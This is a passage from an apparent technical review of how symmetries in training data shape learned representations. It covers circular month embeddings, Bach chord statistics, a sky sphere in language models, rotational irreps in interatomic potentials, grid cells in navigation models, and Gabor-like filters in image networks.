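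The comparison relies on plots, without a numerical score or a shuffled baseline, and some of the structure has other causes. Gemma reads years digit by digit, so 1735 and 1835 are more similar than the theory predicts. The strongest pattern for the states separated names with two tokens from the rest, and the researchers left it out. But the predicted curves used only word counts, so their resemblance to Gemma's activations is more informative than if they had been fitted to those activations.

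Gemma uses context to reduce a distortion in how it represents "May", which a fixed embedding cannot do. When the prompt was just the name of a month, May stayed out of place in every layer. When the words "The month of the year is" came before the name, the distortion faded from layer to layer. The theory does not explain this use of context.

### Deleting what the text says about pairs of months

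If the circle comes from the co-occurrences between months, removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as deleting every sentence in which two months occur together, though they changed the matrix instead of the text. They set P_ij to P_i P_j for every pair of months, which makes the whole 12×12 block zero.

The month embeddings still formed a circle, with the months in the right order, and their inner products came close to the deleted values. The embeddings had 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. With enough dimensions to reproduce M exactly, they would also have reproduced the zeros, so the recovery depends on compression.

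The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each word i has a peak season tᵢ and that its frequency at time t is P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is largest at zero. If words occur independently at any given time of year, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K depends only on the difference between the two peak seasons. All the seasonal words together therefore form one large symmetric table. Its leading eigenvalues, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Changing the 144 entries for the months has a fixed effect, so it hardly alters the leading eigenvectors when there are many seasonal words.

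A smaller experiment supports this account. Karkada and colleagues kept the month block set to zero and computed embeddings for only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. The months again formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months were no longer in order. With larger sets of seasonal words, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of seasonal words.

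The relevant symmetry therefore belongs to much of the vocabulary, not only to the twelve months. Words also differ in ways unrelated to the season. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) had modeled yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a noun is plural, and explained analogies like "king − man + woman = queen" in a similar way. Karkada and colleagues combine the two models and show that season and attributes occupy perpendicular directions, so the circle remains.

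### From cycles to other groups

Storan and colleagues extend the eigenvector argument to word statistics with other symmetries. They assume that the words correspond one to one with the elements of a finite group and that applying the same group element to both words leaves M unchanged. The entry for words g and h is then a function of g⁻¹h alone, written C(g⁻¹h).

For each irrep ρ of dimension d, the matrix Ĉ(ρ) = Σ_g C(g)ρ(g) has d eigenvectors u with eigenvalues λ. Storan and colleagues prove that each of them contributes d dimensions to the embedding, in which word g has the position

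√(λd/|G|) · ρ(g)u

if λ is positive. The text determines λ and u, and the group determines everything else. (Complex irreps need an extra step to make the coordinates real.)

S_3 provides a small example. Suppose six words correspond to the symmetries of a triangle, and let C be 1.5 at the identity, 0.5 at both rotations, 0.5 at the reflection that fixes corner 1, and 0 at the other two reflections. The eigenvalues are:

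| Irrep | Eigenvalue | Dimensions | Arrangement of the six words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 3 | 1 | Removed by centering |
| Sign | 2 | 1 | Two groups of three |
| Two-dimensional, first u | 1.5 | 2 | Three pairs at the corners of a triangle |
| Two-dimensional, second u | 0.5 | 2 | Six corners of a hexagon |

The words in each pair differ by the favored reflection. They co-occur often, so they have the same position in the stronger plane and differ only in the weaker one.

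*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same analysis to taxonomies, which fit a group less neatly. There, two words co-occur less the farther apart they are on a tree.

### Chords in Bach's chorales

Storan and colleagues tested the non-commutative theory on music, treating chords as words. They extracted about 24,000 chords from 371 chorales by Johann Sebastian Bach and studied the 24 major and minor triads, such as C major and C minor. Transposition moves every note of a chord up by the same number of semitones. Inversion mirrors the notes, which turns major chords into minor ones. Together these operations form D_12, the 24-element symmetry group of a regular 12-sided polygon. For any two triads, exactly one element of this group turns the first into the second.

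To test the symmetry, the researchers replaced all entries of the co-occurrence table that the group treats as equivalent with their average. They then measured how much of the variation in the table these averages explain (R²), and did the same for other possible symmetries:

| Assumed symmetry | Free numbers | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
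| One cycle through all 24 chords | 13 | 0.699 |
| One cycle of 12, each major chord merged with its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 |
| PLR group, another classic group in music theory | 19 | 0.442 |

Adding inversion removes seven free numbers, so it cannot raise R², but it lowers it by less than 0.01. The PLR group has just as many free numbers but explains only about half as much variance. None of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords reached an R² of 0.822.

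The theory then predicts that each plane of the embedding contains two rings of equal radius, one for major and one for minor chords. On average, 0.958 of the leading plane's power was in one two-dimensional irrep, compared with 1/6 for a random plane. Each semitone is a turn of 150° in this irrep, so seven semitones, a fifth in music, add up to 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbors on each ring, and the plane reproduces the circle of fifths from music theory. The predicted and actual positions in this plane had a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords. For the next two planes, the similarity was 0.94 and 0.80.

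These last scores provide little evidence about inversion. The block for this irrep contains the same functions as the waves that transposition alone would give on the major and minor chords, so the power share would be the same without inversion. Inversion adds the requirement that the two rings have equal radii, which cosine similarity can't detect because it ignores length. The evidence for a non-commutative symmetry comes from the comparison of R² values.

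Storan and colleagues also used some of the chorales to predict the embeddings of others. With only 12 chorales, the table averaged over transposition and inversion predicted the held-out half with a similarity of 0.892. The unaveraged table needed about 50 chorales to match this, but did slightly better than the averaged one when both used half of the collection. Knowing the symmetry therefore makes up for a shortage of data, which is a more useful result than a good fit to the same table.

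ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, also has a circle of fifths. Its average activations for the 24 triads matched the predicted rings with a similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled chords. But the researchers based this prediction on a C estimated from the inner products of ChordBERT's own activations, not from the chorales' statistics, and they chose the layer because the relevant irrep was strong there. The result shows that the activations have roughly the right symmetry, but not that chord statistics caused it.

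### The night sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, reported finding a spherical representation of the sky in large language models. They gave seven open models 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They reduced the activations to eight principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the objects' positions on a unit sphere. They tested the map by predicting each object's position from a fit to all the others.

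In six of the models, all but gpt-oss-120b, the map explained up to 65–85% of the variance, with median errors as low as 12–21° (a typical constellation has a radius of 10–15°). The signal was much weaker when the prompts were not about closeness in the sky.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich ruled out two simpler explanations. A flat star chart has a longitude-like coordinate that jumps from 360° back to 0°, and they found no sign of one in the leading components. A star's distance from the center of the fitted sphere also did not reliably reflect how far away the star is. They called the sphere the first known "irreducible" feature manifold that is curved and has more than one dimension. By "irreducible" they meant that it is not a product of one-dimensional features, a sense unrelated to irreps. *There is a globe in your LLM* had already described linear probes that predict the three-dimensional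 coordinates of landmarks on Earth from the activations of Llama 2.

It is unclear what the models use the sphere for. When asked directly for coordinates, gpt-oss-120b located more than 70% of the objects to within 1°, even though its sphere was the hardest to decode. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also left open whether co-occurrence statistics could explain the sphere.

Storan and colleagues took up this question. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the embedding consists of spherical harmonics, the counterparts of waves on a sphere, which also appear in neural networks for atoms. They come in sets of 2ℓ + 1 for each degree ℓ. The theory gives all harmonics of the same degree the same strength, √c_ℓ, where

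c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt

Here t is the cosine of the angle and runs from −1 to 1, and P_ℓ is a standard polynomial of degree ℓ (for example, P₁(t) = t). The three harmonics of degree 1 are the x, y and z coordinates, so they form the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found. The theory predicts five more dimensions of degree 2, seven of degree 3, and so on, as long as c_ℓ is positive.

The theorem strictly requires objects that cover the whole sphere evenly. No rotation other than the identity maps the set of 188 objects onto itself, so the group symmetry is only approximate here, as it is when the objects are years. Storan and colleagues compensated by giving less weight to objects in crowded regions.

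They reanalyzed the released activations. In Mistral Large 2, the angle between two objects explained 49% of the variation in the inner products of their activations, compared with 0.2% after shuffling. The first four components were mostly of degree 1 and the next four mostly of degree 2. The theory predicts three and five, and the extra component of degree 1 is probably due to a direction that separates stars from constellations. Storan and colleagues then chose the subspaces that best matched the harmonics and compared the objects' positions:

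| Harmonics | Source | Cosine similarity | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | Mistral Large 2 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Degree 2 | Mistral Large 2 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Degree 1 | Four astronomy books | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Degree 2 | Four astronomy books | 0.39 | 0.27 |

(For the books, they used the leading components without this selection.) Five of the seven models had strong blocks like this. Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and gpt-oss-120b was again the exception.

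Storan and colleagues conclude that the representation "is not a sphere" but a set of spherical harmonics. The disagreement is smaller than this suggests, because adding degree-2 coordinates bends the sphere into more dimensions without tearing it or joining separate points, just as the second wave bends the circle of months into a saddle. Their reanalysis finds new structure beyond the first three dimensions.

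The blocks are also somewhat weaker evidence for the symmetry than they appear from the scores, because any representation that changes smoothly across the sky has most of its variation in low degrees. The symmetry further predicts that the components should not mix degrees, and in Mistral Large 2 they have 50–90% of their power in a single degree. However, the harmonics come from the objects' true positions, so this test depends less on the model's own activations than the one on ChordBERT.

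### Star guides as a source

The astronomy books provide the missing evidence from text, though it is weak. Storan and colleagues started with 24 public-domain books and kept those in which how often two objects co-occurred was significantly correlated with the cosine of the angle between them. This left four star guides, which total 131,000 words and mention 39 objects often enough to analyze. In the much larger Wikipedia sample, the correlation was only 0.01, partly because many star names have other meanings.

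This selection favors the result for degree 1, because P₁ is the cosine itself and a positive correlation with the cosine is nearly the same as a positive c₁. The shuffled baseline of 0.22 does not account for the choice of books. The selection affects degree 2 less, but the similarity there, 0.39, is only just above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results, 0.35.

The small amount of text could explain why the books match the theory less well than Mistral does. In simulated corpora of the same size with exact symmetry, the similarity for degree 1 was usually between 0.27 and 0.56, so the books' 0.55 is about as high as one could expect. The simulated similarity reached Mistral's level with 32 to 64 times as much text, which a large model could plausibly have seen. But the simulation assumes the symmetry, and nobody has calculated the predicted harmonics from Mistral's training data.

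### What changes when the model is nonlinear

The theorems of Karkada and colleagues and of Storan and colleagues concern embeddings that factorize a matrix, whereas language models learn to predict the next token through many nonlinear layers. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) addresses the difference in training objective. It keeps the standard next-token prediction loss but replaces everything below the last layer with one freely adjustable vector per prompt, subject to a limit on total size.

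Suppose seven prompts ask when a project will be finished if it starts on Monday, Tuesday and so on. Du and colleagues prove that if the correct probabilities for the answer shift by one day whenever the start day does, the best possible scores form a circulant matrix. The inner products between the output vectors for the seven days also form a circulant matrix, as do those between the prompt vectors. Output vectors in Mistral-7B had approximately this pattern.

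A circulant pattern alone does not guarantee a visible circle. The identity matrix is also circulant, but it would place the seven days all the same distance apart. Du and colleagues show that this equal spacing is optimal when the answers are fully interchangeable, like colors in a question about someone's favorite. That agrees with Schur's lemma, because the permutations of the colors leave only one nontrivial irrep. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses a similar simplified model and relates the learned vectors to the singular vectors of a table showing which tokens can follow each context.

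Nonlinear units can remove the circle altogether. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct their input, on 12 features whose cyclic correlations were the same in every case. A linear autoencoder kept the leading waves, as the eigenvector argument predicts. One with ReLU units did the same when it had fewer than six dimensions for the 12 features. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions and used the ReLU units to block the interference between them. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction and the cyclic structure disappeared from the weights.

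Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the weights. Using the correlations requires a total squared weight of about m, the number of dimensions, while blocking interference requires a squared weight of about one per feature. Strong compression and weight decay therefore favor the waves. When they compressed the 10,000 most frequent words of a Wikipedia corpus, excluding common function words, into 1,000 dimensions with ReLU units, the months again formed a circle.

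## Do networks for atoms and navigation learn spatial harmonics?

Rotations and shifts in ordinary space also form groups. The harmonics of rotations are spherical harmonics, and those of shifts are plane waves. Storan and colleagues found spherical harmonics in language models' activations for the night sky. Predicting the behavior of atoms is a task with rotational symmetry, and tracking a moving animal's position is a task with shift symmetry. Both kinds of harmonics appear in trained networks, but usually as mixtures, and which ones appear depends heavily on the network's design and training targets.

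### Energy, force and the rotation group

An interatomic potential is a model that takes the types and positions of a set of atoms and predicts their energy and the force on each atom. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, so energy is invariant. The forces on its atoms rotate with the molecule, so force is equivariant.

Each irrep of the rotation group has a degree ℓ = 0, 1, 2, ... and dimension 2ℓ + 1. Energy has degree 0 and force has degree 1. Stress, which describes how a material resists deformation, is a symmetric 3×3 matrix with six independent numbers. The trace has degree 0, and the remaining five numbers form an irrep of degree 2.

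If the group also includes inversion, which sends every point to the opposite side of the origin, each degree comes in two versions that differ in whether inversion changes their sign. Inversion reverses an ordinary vector but not a pseudovector, such as the cross product of two ordinary vectors. A pseudoscalar, such as the signed volume spanned by three ordinary vectors, is a single number that changes sign under inversion, so it can distinguish a left-handed molecule from its right-handed mirror image.

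Many potentials have these rules built in. Their features are blocks of 2ℓ + 1 numbers, and every operation keeps the blocks intact. Ordinary layers do not, as *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) shows with an example in the plane. A half turn takes the vector (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which a ReLU turns into (0, 0), but applying the ReLU first and then the half turn gives (−1, −1).

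Unconstrained potentials use ordinary layers and learn rotational symmetry from randomly rotated training examples. According to *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026), they can be as accurate as the best equivariant networks.

### Finding irreps by rotating the input

In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied one such potential, the Point-Edge Transformer (PET). For each atom, PET receives the distances and directions to its neighbors. The researchers trained PET for 2,000 passes through a varied set of molecules and materials to predict energy, forces and stress.

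PET has no weight vector with one entry per rotation, so the power share of its weights is not defined. Domina and colleagues instead measured how the features respond when the input rotates. They took a structure x, applied many rotations and inversions g, and recorded the features t(gx). This makes t a function on the group, which the group Fourier transform can split into irreps. The contribution of irrep α is

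B_α = d_α² · ⟨ ‖ ⟨χ_α(h⁻¹) t(hgx)⟩_h ‖² ⟩_g

where d_α is the dimension, χ_α is the character and the angle brackets are averages over the group. The inner average keeps only the part of t that belongs to α, and the outer one measures its squared size. The contributions of all irreps add up to the average squared size of t.

If a neuron receives a direction of length 1 and outputs its component along a fixed axis, its response lies entirely in degree 1. Adding a ReLU changes the shares to 37.5% in degree 0, 50% in degree 1 and 11.7% in degree 2, with less than 1% in higher degrees. So a neuron with simple weights can still have a response that mixes degrees. The response contains no pseudo irreps, because a pseudovector requires at least two input vectors and a pseudoscalar at least three.

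### What each layer contains

PET's layers follow this pattern:

| Stage | Irreps in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Geometric input | Degrees 0 and 1 only |
| Features of single neighbors | Higher degrees, but no pseudo irreps |
| After attention combines neighbors | Weak pseudo irreps as well |
| Combined output of the main network | Mostly degree 0, with little above degree 2 |
| Last nonlinear layer | A richer mixture, especially for forces |
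| Predictions | Mainly the irreps of the target |

The final readout is linear, so it can only pick out the required irreps from the mixture already present in the last nonlinear layer.

Degree 0 already dominated in PET with random weights, so the network did not learn that dominance. For about the first 20 training passes, the predictions remained mostly invariant whatever the target. The degree-1 part of the forces then quickly became dominant, while higher degrees and pseudo irreps also grew stronger. The degree-2 part of the stress appeared only after about 200 passes. As the errors fell, the predictions became more concentrated on the correct irreps.

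Domina and colleagues report these results for whole layers rather than individual neurons, so a mixed layer could consist of neurons that each respond in one irrep or neurons that each respond in several. They note that their measure would also work on a single neuron, so it could be used to tell these cases apart.

In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing specialization. They trained versions of PET to predict several further quantities, including the chemical shielding that determines a molecule's nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum. The shielding has a scalar part, a pseudovector part and a part of degree 2, and they gave each part its own final nonlinear layers. The features in these layers expressed the required irrep more strongly than shared features did, but remained mixed. Even the features for the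 pseudovector consisted mostly of ordinary irreps.

So a network can predict a quantity in one irrep without devoting its last hidden layer to that irrep. The theorems on group composition don't cover this case, and nobody has extended the margin or energy argument to a network like PET.

### Irreps that are hard to learn

PET starts with almost no signal in the pseudo irreps or in high degrees, so Domina and colleagues tested it on targets that require them. The first target was a pseudoscalar built from signed volumes, computed for 1,000 slightly distorted copies of a small molecule with five different atoms. For about 120 passes through the data, the error hardly changed and the pseudo irreps stayed almost inactive. The pseudo irreps then grew in all the layers that can produce them, and the error fell steeply. The delay resembles grokking, except that the training error also plateaued.

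The second target was the degree-8 part of the electron density in organic molecules. Standard PET never learned it and ended up predicting zero. Replacing the directions in the input with spherical harmonics up to degree 2 did not help, but harmonics up to degree 4 or 8 did.

This failure seems to depend on training with the degree-8 part alone. Abbott and colleagues found that the extra harmonics made little difference when the target included all degrees from 0 upwards. On slightly disordered gold crystals, PET predicted parts of a quantum-mechanical matrix up to degree 6 with similar errors at every degree, but a potential with built-in symmetry generalized well only up to the highest degree that its features included directly. Each gold atom's surroundings are nearly octahedral, and an octahedron has no angular pattern of degree 1, 2 or 3 from which to build the higher ones.

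### The remaining error

To measure how far the predictions depart from equivariance, Domina and colleagues rotated the input, rotated the prediction back and calculated the standard deviation over all rotations. They divided this by the prediction error for the same structure. The median ratio was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. (They predicted forces and stress directly. If one calculates forces as the slope of the energy instead, their equivariance follows from the energy's invariance.)

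PET's symmetry is poor by a stricter standard. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) tested many potentials on a scale where 1 means exact equivariance. Those with built-in rotational equivariance scored above 0.98, while PET and two other unconstrained families scored close to 0. The test does not compare predictions with correct values, so this result is compatible with the earlier one. PET's asymmetry is easy to detect but smaller than its other errors.

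Some asymmetry is probably unavoidable in PET. In the exactly equivariant networks that Shahverdi and colleagues analyzed, each group element reorders a layer's neurons, possibly with sign flips. A finite layer has only finitely many such rearrangements, so they cannot change continuously with rotation, and every neuron would have to be rotation-invariant. Their theorem does not cover PET, but PET also consists of ordinary neurons.

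Abbott and colleagues found several ways to reduce the asymmetry:

- Larger models had smaller equivariance errors. For the degree-3 and degree-4 parts of the electron density, the error fell three- to fourfold between models with 2.8 million and 64.9 million parameters, though it was still at least half as large as the remaining error.
- Separate final layers for each irrep reduced it by 13–25% in the larger models for carbon shielding.
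- Averaging N independently trained models reduced it roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so four models halved it.

The asymmetry often indicates a structure that the model has not learned well. For one molecule, the agreement between predicted and reference Raman spectra varied from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on the molecule's orientation. Averaging over all orientations did not bring the predicted spectrum closer to the reference, so the asymmetry was not the main cause of the error.

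Domina and colleagues also examined PoLAr-MAE, a network that classifies particle tracks in a neutrino detector. Its features were also mostly invariant, with very weak pseudo irreps. Rotating the input changed the predicted class of a few points, mainly in fine structures where the classification was already unreliable.

### Path integration and hexagonal grids

Path integration means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Like modular addition, it is a group composition task, but it combines shifts in the plane instead of numbers.

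Navigation in mammals involves grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex. A grid cell fires whenever the animal is near a point of a regular lattice that covers the floor, in which each point has six nearest neighbors. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and the scale of the lattice differs between modules.

A plane wave cos(k·x) varies along the direction of the vector k and is constant across it, so a neuron with this response fires in parallel bands. To get a grid, take three vectors of equal length at angles of 120° and add the waves:

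cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x)

The sum reaches its maximum of 3 where all three crests coincide, and these points form the lattice of a grid cell.

Each plane wave, together with its sine, corresponds to one conjugate pair of irreps of the group of shifts. An ideal grid cell combines three such waves, so its power share is only 1/3 once its average is removed, and it is not a harmonic feature in the sense of the group composition theorems. But the three waves belong to a single irrep of the larger group that also includes rotations by 60°. A theory of grid cells therefore has to explain why the three waves occur together, since shift symmetry alone does not explain it.

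### From shifts to waves

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *On Path Integration of Grid Cells*, described the activity of all the cells at position x as a vector v(x) and required that a step Δx always change it in the same way:

v(x + Δx) = M(Δx) v(x)

The matrix M depends on the step but not on the position. Two steps in succession must have the same effect as their sum, so the matrices form a representation of the group of shifts. If the matrices only rotate v(x), each cell's activity is a sum of plane waves.

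*Actionable Neural Representations* (Dorrell, Latham and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same condition. In its model, the activity of N neurons contains fewer than N/2 different frequencies, because each frequency needs a sine and a cosine. But the condition allows any mixture of these waves, and random mixtures do not resemble grid cells.

Gao and colleagues add the condition that a small step of a given length must change v(x) by the same amount in every direction. They prove that three waves at 120° satisfy it, but so do two perpendicular waves of equal wavelength, which form a square grid, because cos²θ + sin²θ is the same in every direction. The theorem shows that hexagonal grids are possible but not that they are necessary, which the paper leaves to future work.

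Their experiments did produce hexagonal grids. They trained a model with 192 cells, divided by design into 16 modules. The cells' activity also had to predict the activity of place cells, neurons that each fire around a single location. After training, 73% of the model's cells passed a standard test for hexagonal grids. The grids disappeared without the condition on directions but survived when the researchers allowed negative connections to the place cells.

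### Why non-negative activity favors three waves

Dorrell and colleagues use different constraints. Firing rates cannot be negative, each neuron has a fixed average squared activity, and the code must separate positions that are far enough apart. A wave has negative values, so a neuron needs a constant background to keep its activity at or above zero. The background uses up activity without helping to distinguish positions. For waves of equal height, the cost is easy to calculate:

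| Pattern | Lowest value | Background needed | Share of squared activity that varies with position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wave (bands) | −1 | 1 | 33% |
| Two perpendicular waves (square grid) | −2 | 2 | 20% |
| Three waves at 120° (hexagonal grid) | −1.5 | 1.5 | 40% |

The hexagonal grid wastes the least. Adding waves of higher frequency can reduce the background further, and Dorrell and colleagues find that every lattice is equally good if all frequencies are available. Hexagonal grids are better because the useful frequencies are limited. Very slow waves hardly vary over the area the animal visits, and very fast ones mostly separate points that are already close together. A hexagonal lattice of frequencies fits more waves between these limits than any other lattice.

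The limit on the number of frequencies also explains why the cells form modules. Shifting a grid changes the phases of its waves but not their frequencies, so many neurons with shifted copies of the same pattern can share the same few frequencies. Several modules appear because one module gives the same response at every point of its lattice, and another with an unrelated frequency can distinguish these points.

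In their review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) report that with enough neurons, the best code under these constraints consists of place cells rather than hexagonal grids, even with path integration. A step then passes activity from one place cell to its neighbor. The population contains waves of many frequencies, but each neuron is localized, like the one-hot weights that satisfy invariance without being harmonic.

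The theories also predict regular lattices in other dimensions. Grid cells recorded in three-dimensional spaces instead appear to fire at irregularly scattered points.

### Do trained networks find grids on their own?

Two studies from 2018 suggested that training on path integration is enough to produce grid-like units. Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to output an agent's coordinates and found units whose activity formed grids or bands across space, although the grids were often square. Banino and colleagues trained a larger navigation system and found grid-like units in a layer with heavy dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

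In 2019, Sorscher and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict place cells and obtained clearer hexagonal grids. Gao and colleagues later scored this network and the one by Banino and colleagues with the measure they used for their own model. The average score was 0.18 for Banino's network, 0.48 for Sorscher's and 0.90 for Gao's.

In *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) challenged the conclusion that the task produces the grids. They trained networks with many different settings and found that almost all learned path integration but almost none developed grids. The exceptions had training targets chosen and finely tuned to produce grids, and the resulting units lacked important properties of real grid cells.

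The most important choice was the shape of the place cells that the network had to predict. Sorscher and colleagues used a difference of two Gaussians, which has a central peak surrounded by a dip, instead of a single Gaussian.

If place cells of the same shape cover the space evenly, the matrix of correlations between positions has plane waves as eigenvectors. The cells' shape changes only the eigenvalues, which set the strength of each wave. For a single Gaussian, the longest waves are the strongest. Subtracting a wider Gaussian removes them and leaves a peak at one wavelength. If the two Gaussians have widths of s and 2s and equal total activity, that wavelength is about 6.5s in every direction. Requiring activity to be non-negative then favors combining three of these waves into a hexagonal grid.

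The dispute is therefore mostly about the eigenvalues. Translation symmetry predicts waves, but Sorscher and colleagues' choice of target made one wavelength dominant.

Sorscher and colleagues published a reply, and Schaeffer and others responded in two further papers. Dorrell and Whittington, whose own theory is one of those under review, think the need for finely tuned settings does not rule out the theory, since the brain might have such settings. They consider the shape of the place cells a more serious problem. A single Gaussian fits real place cells better, and many realistic shapes do not produce grids in this framework.

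### What path integration contributes

Grids can appear without path integration. When researchers optimize a non-negative code to predict the difference-of-Gaussians targets, or to preserve short distances, the cells develop hexagonal patterns. But their lattices fall into two groups rotated 30° from each other, which recordings from animals do not show. Adding path integration aligns the groups. This makes sense because a step must turn each cell's pattern into another cell's pattern, which is simple if the patterns are shifted copies of each other. So path integration shapes the representation, although it does not explain why the patterns are hexagonal.

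Later models avoid the unrealistic place cells by using a "conformal" condition, which requires steps of equal length to change the activity by the same amount in every direction. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) reports hexagonal grids in every type of recurrent network it tested. Dorrell and Whittington show that an optimized version of this condition also favors waves of one length, so it may work for the same reason as the difference of Gaussians. An earlier paper, *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022), also notes this similarity and leaves open whether the hexagons come from the recurrent network or from its interaction with place cells.

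*The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) gives path integration a larger role. A model without path integration produced hexagons only with explicit penalties on the size of the representation and on the cells' activity. A recurrent network that integrated movements produced hexagons without these penalties, but its training still included the conformal condition.

### The cells that do the integration

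Grid cells may not be necessary for path integration in standard recurrent networks. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies, by Schøyen and colleagues and by Pettersen and colleagues, in which networks could path-integrate without their grid cells, and band-like cells seemed to track position instead. In 2025, Chu and colleagues explained that the network splits movement in the plane into two one-dimensional problems and tracks each with a ring of cells, and that the grid cells then arise from the band cells because the training objective rewards them.

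Band cells are the closest match to what translation symmetry predicts, since a pure plane wave consists of a single irrep and its conjugate. But the studies identified them by their band-like patterns, and the cells' responses need not be exact cosines. Measuring the share of each cell's power in one such pair of irreps would show how close they come.

The brain seems to use a different method. It has cells that respond to both grid position and direction of movement, and their estimated connections match a circuit that shifts activity from one grid cell to the next. In mice, disrupting grid cells while leaving other spatial cells intact impaired path integration. No network trained on path integration has yet reproduced this shifting mechanism.

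## Why do image networks learn localized filters instead of full waves?

Photographs have a shift symmetry too. An edge or a patch of grass can appear anywhere in the frame, so the statistics of natural images hardly change when the images are shifted. According to *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014), the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance between them. The eigenvector argument would then suggest that networks learn plane waves covering the whole input.

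Image networks usually learn many first-layer filters that resemble Gabor filters, which are waves multiplied by a bell-shaped window, so that a few stripes fade out within a small region. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) describes this as a known result in a wide range of settings. A Gabor filter has a dominant frequency, but it is not a harmonic feature. For example, on a ring of 64 positions, a Gabor filter whose window has a standard deviation of four positions has only about 22% of its power at its dominant frequency.

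Not every image network learns Gabor-like filters. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, learned first-layer filters made of patches of opposing colors. These filters were hardly more Gabor-like than random ones.

### Variance favors waves, edges favor local filters

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the filters whose outputs vary most. The variance of a filter's output depends only on the covariance matrix of the pixels, so for shift-symmetric images these filters are waves. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) applied PCA to patches of ImageNet photographs and obtained oscillating filters that spanned the whole patch.

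But for shift-symmetric data, the covariance contains only the strength of each wave, not the relations between the phases of different waves, which determine much of an image's structure. An edge consists of many waves whose phases line up at one place, so the covariance doesn't show whether the images contain edges.

Two older methods use this missing information. In 1996, Olshausen and Field introduced sparse coding, which learns a set of patterns and represents each image patch as a sum of only a few of them. The patterns they found resembled Gabor filters, and many were shifted copies of one another.

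Independent component analysis (ICA) starts by rescaling the data so that every filter of length 1 has an output variance of 1. The covariance matrix is then the identity, so pairwise correlations no longer favor any filter. ICA chooses the filters whose outputs are least Gaussian. A common measure is the excess kurtosis,

E[s⁴]/E[s²]² − 3

for an output s with average zero. It is zero for a Gaussian distribution and positive when most outputs are small and a few are very large. Its lowest possible value is −2, for outputs that are equally often 1 and −1.

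ICA also learns localized filters from photographs, probably because their outputs are less Gaussian than those of full waves. A full wave sums contributions from many distant, nearly independent parts of the image, so by the central limit theorem its output tends towards a Gaussian. A small filter usually covers a smooth surface and occasionally an edge, so its output is usually small but sometimes very large.

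Ricci and colleagues found signs of the same process in three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The excess kurtosis of the first layer's outputs started near zero and rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. In AlexNet, an early image network, the Gabor filters formed during this rise. The timing does not prove that non-Gaussian outputs cause the networks to learn these filters, since any process that produced Gabor filters would also raise the kurtosis.

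### An explanation from the architecture

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, and Hadji and Wildes (2020) argue in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* that this design causes the localization. Waves are the eigenfunctions of convolution, which means that convolution only multiplies each wave by a constant. A network with small filters can use only a windowed piece of a wave, which is a Gabor filter. This argument doesn't depend on the training data, and it implies that such filters should appear in every layer. Hadji and Wildes fitted Gabor-like functions to the filters of three standard networks and report a good fit at all layers. They also cite a 1986 experiment in which a network trained on random noise learned oriented filters.

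However, this argument cannot explain why a network learns one filter rather than another, because waves are eigenfunctions of convolution with any filter. The color patches that networks learn from CIFAR-10 are also hard to reconcile with an explanation that doesn't depend on the data.

### The same correlations with and without edges

A better test removes the small window and varies the data. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) reports experiments on fully connected networks, in which every hidden neuron receives all the pixels. The inputs were artificial 28×28-pixel images whose edges wrap around, so their shifts form a group and the symmetry is exact.

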